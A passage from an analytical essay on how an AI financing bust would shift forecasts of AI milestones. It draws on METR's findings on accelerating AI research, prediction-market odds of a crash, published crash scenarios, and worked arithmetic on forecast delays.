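The size of the speed-up is much less certain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on open-ended research may be slower. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers from this that AI could be fully improving itself in less than a year, though he says bottlenecks may still appear.

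METR looked at a company whose compute spending had been quadrupling each year, so the absence of a bottleneck there is weak evidence about what would happen if it stopped getting new chips. METR's finding, as Lorica reports it, is about training compute, so it also doesn't rule out Tadepalli's suggestion that more compute for experiments contributed to the acceleration.

Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That reason is slight evidence that better methods played a large part, since rivals already know they can buy more chips.

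OpenAI's record of pretraining loss is harder to interpret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that progress in AI comes mostly from training models to predict, or equivalently to compress, a huge body of data. Loss measures how badly a model predicts that data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated that OpenAI's loss began falling about seven times faster in early 2026. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and it also falls over time. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

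Larger training runs and better algorithms both reduce loss, so a graph of loss against time can't separate their effects, but a graph of loss against training compute could. If the 2026 models fell on the same line as the older ones, more compute would explain the improvement. Much lower loss for the same compute would be due to better algorithms or data.

gw's explanation for the sudden fall in loss in OpenAI's models involves both spare compute and two years of accumulated research. The evidence for the research is a remark that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made around March 2026 about a model known as Spud. Halstead had mentioned a rumoured "pretraining overhang" in August, before OpenAI published the data. On this account, human researchers did much of the work over those two years, so the fall in loss isn't good evidence that AI can replace chips.

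A METR researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) says that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently rather than having more of it. That fits the Anthropic assessment better than it fits gw's account of OpenAI, and the two companies may have sped up for different reasons.

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, training compute and algorithms each used to provide about half of the progress. If METR's central estimate is right, the pace of progress has doubled. If training compute still contributes the same amount as before, algorithms now contribute three times as much as they did, or about three-quarters of the total. By a rough calculation, if a bust didn't slow algorithms at all, the two-year spending cut would then cause a delay of about four months, compared with eight at the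 old pace. With the lower speed-up of 1.4, the delay would be almost six months.

But if the new algorithmic progress depends on experiments as much as the old progress did, it would slow along with the supply of chips, and the delay would still be about 1.3 years. The evidence from November makes a shorter delay more plausible, mainly if the bust comes after AI has taken over much of the research. It doesn't rule out the 1.3-year delay, because Anthropic's researchers sped up while their supply of chips was growing rapidly.

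## How should the dates change if a bust looks likely or happens?

A financing bust gives forecasters two reasons to expect a milestone later. It leaves developers with fewer chips, which slows AI progress, and it may also reveal that AI was already improving more slowly than forecasters believed. The 1.3-year delay from a two-year spending cut accounts only for the missing chips. Whether to add more delay for slower underlying progress depends on why the funding stopped.

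Suppose a forecaster expects a milestone at the start of 2030, but capital spending halves at the start of 2027 and stays low for two years. If lenders pulled back because interest rates rose, the forecaster has learned nothing new about the technology, and the new date is 1.3 years later, in spring 2031.

Now suppose spending falls by the same amount because the newest models were disappointing, and AI turns out to be progressing at half the speed the forecaster had assumed. Even without a bust, the work expected to take three years would take six, so the milestone would come at the start of 2033. The spending cut adds 1.3 years, which moves it to spring 2034. The forecaster has to move the date by 4.3 years in total, 3 because progress is slower and 1.3 because of the bust.

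The forecaster should have added the other three years earlier, when the disappointing models came out. Adding them again when share prices crash would count the same news twice.

Disappointing models could also make the bust last longer. Investors who left because of high interest rates can come back when rates fall, but those disappointed by AI will want to see better models before they return. If compute growth stayed at 35% of its old rate permanently, the six years of work would take about 17 years.

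A bust could also start because customers won't pay enough for AI, even though it works as well as forecasters expected. In that case, most of the change in the dates should come from having fewer chips. Weak sales are some evidence that models are less useful than their test results suggest, but sales could also be weak because adoption is slow or there are too many competitors.

### What would a crash prove?

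In October 2025, a poster on an online forum asked whether a crash would change people's minds about human-level AI arriving soon. The poster expected investors to be disappointed because they were paying for large productivity gains that weren't appearing. The poster attributed this to basic weaknesses in language models and diminishing returns from more computing power. If that is right, a crash would be delayed evidence that AI progress had been slow.

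One commenter agreed that a crash would make advanced AI harder to build, but expected to learn little from it about how close such AI was. In the commenter's view, export controls on rare earths, trouble at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC or a single disappointing product could set off a crash, so direct information about what models can do would be more useful.

The commenter also pointed out that anyone who would move their dates later after a crash should move them earlier when the market soars. To use invented numbers, suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI has hit a technical limit. If it has, there is a 60% chance of a crash within a year, and if it hasn't, 15%. In 1,000 imagined cases, AI has hit a limit in 100, and 60 of those end in a crash. Of the other 900, 135 do.

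| What happens within a year | Cases with a technical limit | All cases | New chance of a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 60 | 195 | 31% |
| No crash | 40 | 805 | 5% |

A crash raises the forecaster's estimate of the chance of a technical limit from 10% to 30%, so a year without a crash must lower it from 10% to 5%. If the crash clearly had a cause unrelated to AI, such as a rise in interest rates, it was just as likely with or without a technical limit, so the estimate stays at 10%.

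A forecaster who already knows how well the latest models perform also learns less from a crash, because investors are partly reacting to the same results. Good traffic data, for example, could have revealed the telecoms carriers' mistake without a crash. But direct evidence about AI is getting weaker as models become too capable for METR's tasks to measure well, so a forecaster may reasonably give the market somewhat more weight than before.

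The forum poster also doubted that the boom had paid for much fundamental research, as opposed to data centres and work that companies could quickly turn into products. If advanced AI needs ideas that nobody is funding now, a bust would barely slow the search for them. But a forecaster who believes this should already expect advanced AI to arrive late.

Forecasters had a real case to interpret in autumn 2026, when Nvidia's shares fell 47.5% between October 6 and November 20 and the Nasdaq fell 17.9%. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) attributes the selloff to declining confidence, tighter credit and the scandal around Jensen Huang. Voters had also backed limits on data centres, and Reuters reported that US regulators were investigating Nvidia's accounting. Meanwhile, Nvidia reported runaway demand for its chips and raised its revenue outlook for 2027.

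Most of those causes are unrelated to AI's capabilities. The main exception is the fear that AI spending can't last, which is mostly about revenue. On November 10, during the selloff, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier because METR had found faster progress at Anthropic. METR's findings are more direct evidence of AI progress than share prices are, so the selloff alone was a poor reason to conclude that progress had slowed.

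### Busts in published scenarios

Published scenarios give different causes for a crash. In "Plateau", a scenario from Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, AI runs into technical limits. In Firstlinks' *AI economic scenarios*, David Rees, an economist at the investment firm Schroders, describes an "AI Bust" in which technology companies can't earn enough from AI. Donovan's World Economic Forum article, *Anatomy of an AI reckoning* (2026), gives the Swiss bank UBS's view of how a bubble might end. In Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), AI succeeds so well that it ruins other borrowers.

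| Scenario | Cause of the crash | AI afterwards | Dates for AI capability | Dates for the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Technical limits, then a shortage of funding | Stalls in one ending, leaps ahead in the other | Yes, 2025 to 2029 | A few |
| AI Bust | Too little revenue from AI | Not described | None | Late 2026 to late 2028 |
| UBS timeline | Unrealistic expectations | Companies use what they have already built | None | Six months either side of the crash, in no particular year |
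| Citrini | AI replaces office workers, who spend less | Keeps improving | Yes, up to June 2028 | 2026 to June 2028 |

"Plateau" is the most useful of these for AI dates because it covers both funding and capability. In the scenario, developers run short of good training data, and funding for huge data centres gets harder to find. The largest models of mid-2026 still use over 100 times the training compute of GPT-4, because companies had funded the data centres before the downturn. Progress flattens late that year. In early 2027 a fictional company, FrontierAI, stakes everything on a training run five times larger than any before it.

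In one ending, the run brings only modest gains, AI shares collapse, and investors cautiously return during 2028. In the other, the run succeeds and a rival matches it four months later. Both endings follow the same period of weak progress and scarce funding, so a forecaster who took the funding shortage as proof of a technical limit would be right in the first ending and badly wrong in the second.

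The real 2026 has not followed the path in "Plateau", because AI progress sped up instead of flattening. But its order of events is plausible. The crash comes after more than a year of disappointing results, so a careful forecaster would already have moved the dates by then.

In Citrini's scenario, the stock market is a bad guide to AI spending, because share prices fall while companies spend more on AI. The scenario is written as a memo from June 2028, when US unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 index of large US companies is 38% below its October 2026 peak. A typical company has cut its spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raised its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million, so its total costs have fallen. Laid-off workers spend less, software companies default on their loans, and lenders start to worry about mortgages.

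In this scenario, Nvidia still reports record revenue despite the crash, and AI agents carry out research tasks lasting many weeks and write essentially all code. Because funding for AI continues, the crash isn't a financing bust as defined here, and moving AI dates later because of it would be a mistake.

The scenario assumes that lenders who are losing money elsewhere would go on financing data centres, and this is its weak point. Citrini has hyperscalers spending $150–200 billion a quarter, which it meant to sound like a boom. Four hyperscalers actually spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so Citrini's figure would now be a small cut. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, calls the memo highly speculative financial fiction and reports the trading firm's view that the real crisis is ignorance of macroeconomics.

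The purely economic scenarios can still help estimate the size of a spending cut. Rees assumes that markets start to doubt AI's profits in late 2026, about when they did. In this scenario, investment then falls for two years, as it did after the dot-com bubble, and starts to recover in late 2028. Donovan expects AI investment to continue at a slower pace. S&P Global (2025) modelled a harsher crash, in which US shares lose more than half their value and companies cut spending on innovation, but the US avoids a recession.

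After 2000, US technology investment fell 18.6% over two years, according to Gulf Times' *What if the AI boom goes into reverse?*. It fell only 5% after earlier booms ended in 1962 and 1969. These figures cover technology in general, and the companies at the centre of a bust can cut much more. Telecoms network companies, for example, cut their investment by half. The next table applies different cuts to the worked example of the compute stock, with growth returning to its old rate after 2028.

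| Capital spending in 2027 and 2028 | Delay |
|---|---|
| Stays at its 2026 level | 0.6 years |
| Falls 18.6% over the two years | 0.8 years |
| Drops at once to half its 2026 level | 1.3 years |

If spending stops growing, the delay is almost half as long as if spending halves, because spending nearly doubles between 2026 and 2028 in the baseline. A scenario in which investment "continues but slows" can therefore delay AI dates by months.

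None of these scenarios directly shows how long a bust would delay AI. That would take two versions of the same world that differ only in funding. Rees pairs the "AI Bust" with an "AI Boom" that starts from the same market wobble, but in the boom AI also turns out to be profitable and transformative. Any gap in capability between the two would therefore reflect both the bust and this difference in how AI turns out.

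### How likely do forecasters think a crash is?

People who publish odds of a crash are often answering different questions. The forum post *Is the AI industry in a bubble?* lists some ways to decide whether a bubble has popped, such as requiring a few companies' shares to fall by a set percentage for a set time, or waiting until several leading newspapers agree that it has.

In May 2025, a critic of AI companies who posts as Remmelt bet the trader and forecaster Marcus Abramovitch that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. Remmelt would win $25,000 if it did and lose $5,000 if it didn't (Remmelt and Abramovitch, 2025, *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*). Those stakes break even at a 16.7% chance of a crash. Remmelt first put the chance at about 25% and later lowered it to one in eight, while Abramovitch put it at about 4%.

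Remmelt and Abramovitch defined a crash as at least two of three things: OpenAI's yearly revenue below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's below $400 million, or Nvidia's quarterly data centre revenue below $8.5 billion. By early 2026, as a commenter on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* worked out, both developers had already earned too much for Remmelt to win. Nvidia's latest quarter was more than 12 times its threshold. Abramovitch was right, but the bet measured revenue from customers, and a financing bust could have happened without meeting its conditions.

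Remmelt has also forecast something closer to a financing bust, with a large cut in AI investment and a crash in AI shares, both lasting at least three months, by August 2029. In the comments on *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, the odds started above 80% and rose above 90%. They fell to 40% after the 2024 US election because Remmelt had underestimated how quickly technology leaders would gain influence over the government. They then rose to 50%, 60% and 70%, partly because Microsoft cancelled data centre deals. No one can score the forecast yet, but a swing of about 50 percentage points suggests that we shouldn't put much confidence in any of these numbers.

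Prediction markets, where traders buy and sell bets on future events, provide more odds.

| Question | When | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold: AI bubble pops in 2025 | December 2025 | 5% | No |
| Manifold: AI bubble pops in 2026 | March 2026 | 25% | Open |
| Polymarket: AI bubble bursts in 2026 | June 2026 | 22.5% | Open |
| Polymarket: AI bubble bursts in 2026 | October 10, 2026 | 6% | Open |

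The first figure comes from Manifold's *Are we currently in an AI economic bubble?*, where traders also gave a 51% chance that AI was in a bubble. Many of them evidently expected a bubble to last. Manifold's traders bet play money, while Polymarket's bet real money.

The two 2026 questions define a burst bubble so differently that the same events could count on Manifold and not on Polymarket. Manifold's *AI bubble pops in 2026?* requires a sustained 20% fall in seven big technology stocks, or a 15% fall in the Nasdaq-100 that major media blame on an AI bubble. Polymarket requires at least three events from a list, according to Accrue's *AI bubble burst by...?*. The list includes Nvidia's shares closing 50% below their peak, a fund of semiconductor shares closing 40% below its peak, OpenAI or Anthropic going bankrupt, and H100 rents staying at $1 an hour or less for five days. On November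 20, Nvidia's shares were within about 5% of meeting their condition, but H100s had rented for $2.74 an hour in October.

Accrue's *AI industry downturn by December 31 2025* records that Polymarket's earlier deadlines, the end of 2025 and March 2026, passed without a downturn. That is a weak test, because if a crash comes once in ten years, someone who gives it a 2% chance every year will look right nine times before missing the crash.

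Prediction-market odds seem to be a poor early warning of a bust. Polymarket put a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting in 2026 four days after Nvidia's peak, at the start of a fall that wiped out nearly half the company's value (24/7 Wall St., *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year*, 2026). Its traders had predicted the direction of Nvidia's shares correctly nearly 79% of the time before they missed October's drop (Thoelcke, *Polymarket Traders Missed Nvidia's October Drop. Here's What They Predict for November*, 2026). On Kalshi, the chance that the S&P 500 would pass 8,000 in 2026 fell from 72% on October 13 to 6% on November 20 (EconoTimes, *Kalshi 2026 S&P 500 8,000 Odds Fall to 6%*, 2026).

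Converting forecasts to a constant annual probability makes them comparable across different periods. Abramovitch's 4% over 20 months is about 2% a year, and Remmelt's original 80% over five years is about 28% a year. These forecasts are for different events, but the range is so wide that any calculation should use several values.

### Adding the risk of a bust to a forecast

Before a bust happens, a forecaster can add the average delay it would cause:

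average shift = chance that a bust starts early enough × delay if it does

A bust takes roughly a year to reduce chip deliveries, so only a bust in the next three years would delay a milestone that is four years away. If the chance of a bust is 15% each year, the chance of one within three years is 1 − 0.85³ = 39%. If a bust would delay the milestone by 1.3 years, the average shift is 0.39 × 1.3 = 0.5 years.

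| Milestone without a bust | Chance of an early enough bust, at 15% a year | Shift at 5% a year | Shift at 15% a year | Shift at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year away | 0% | none | none | none |
| 4 years away | 39% | 0.2 years | 0.5 years | 0.9 years |
| 10 years away | 77% | 0.5 years | 1.0 year | 1.2 years |

The table counts at most one bust. It slightly overstates the shifts, because a bust that starts to reduce chip supply just before the milestone causes only part of the full delay.

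The chance of a bust makes no difference to a milestone a year away, such as the Automated Coder under Kokotajlo's August median of November 2027. Lifland's August median of January 2030 is about three years away, and a 15% chance of a bust each year would move it by roughly four months. Lifland's median moved much more than that between April and August 2026.

The AI Futures Project's dates probably leave out a bust, but not every forecast needs this correction. Forecasters on the site Metaculus predict when someone will actually build and announce a "weakly general" AI system, so they should already have allowed for a bust. In June 2026 their median was June 2028, with a range from November 2026 to March 2032. The late end is more than twice as far from the median as the early end, possibly in part because of the risk of a bust.

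### Why the late dates move most

An average can hide how unevenly a bust affects a forecast. Suppose the median date for a milestone is four years away, and the milestone has about a two-thirds chance of arriving within a year of that date (a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one year). Suppose also that there is a 10% chance of a severe bust that delays it by five years.

| Part of the forecast | Without the risk of a bust | With it | Shift |
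|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 2.7 years | 2.8 years | under a month |
| Median | 4.0 years | 4.1 years | under 2 months |
| Average | 4.0 years | 4.5 years | 6 months |
| 90th percentile | 5.3 years | 6.9 years | 1.6 years |
| 95th percentile | 5.6 years | 9.0 years | 3.4 years |

The reason is easier to see with 100 equally likely futures. In ten of them, a bust delays the milestone by five years, to later than in nearly all the others. The median is the date by which 50 futures have reached the milestone, and those 50 must now come almost entirely from the 90 without a bust. Around the four-year mark, about three of those 90 reach it each month, so the median moves by less than two months. But the 95th percentile requires 95 futures, so it doesn't come until half of the delayed ones have reached the milestone too.

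A forecaster who publishes only a median can therefore take a severe bust seriously but hardly change that number. Someone planning for the chance that AI arrives late should look at the 90th or 95th percentile.

Real forecasts often have much longer tails. The 90th percentile of Lifland's August forecast was October 2070, and a delay of 1.3 years would barely change that. A lasting slowdown would matter more. If a bust started now, and compute growth fell to 35% of its old rate after a year and never recovered, a milestone ten years away would take almost 27 years. If that has a 10% chance and the usual 1.3-year delay has a 90% chance, the average delay is 2.8 years, although the median is still 1.3.

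### When a bust looks likely or has begun

The same arithmetic tells a forecaster how much to react to bad financial news. Take a milestone four years away, with 0.5 years already added for the ordinary risk of a bust. If the credit tightening of autumn 2026 persuades the forecaster that there is a 30% chance that a bust is now beginning, the new shift is

0.3 × 1.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.7 years

The forecast moves by only about three months. If the bust then becomes certain, the shift rises to the full 1.3 years.

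The forecaster had already added a full year to the date of a milestone ten years away, because a bust was likely at some point. When the bust starts, it adds only 0.3 years more, unless another bust is likely to follow. The date of a milestone one year away doesn't change at all. The start of a bust should therefore change the dates of milestones between these two the most.

These shifts account only for the lost chips, so the forecaster also has to judge what caused the bust. The price of renting chips would help, because it should hold steady or rise if lenders left over high interest rates while customers still wanted AI. If the price collapsed, customers were probably buying less, and tests of new models would then show whether that was because the technology had stalled.

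Those tests get harder to interpret once the bust has reduced the supply of chips, because developers with less compute would release weaker models than planned, or release them later, even if AI had hit no technical limit. A forecaster who had already added 1.3 years for the missing chips should expect some slowdown in test results, and move the dates later again only if progress slowed by more than the chip shortage would explain.
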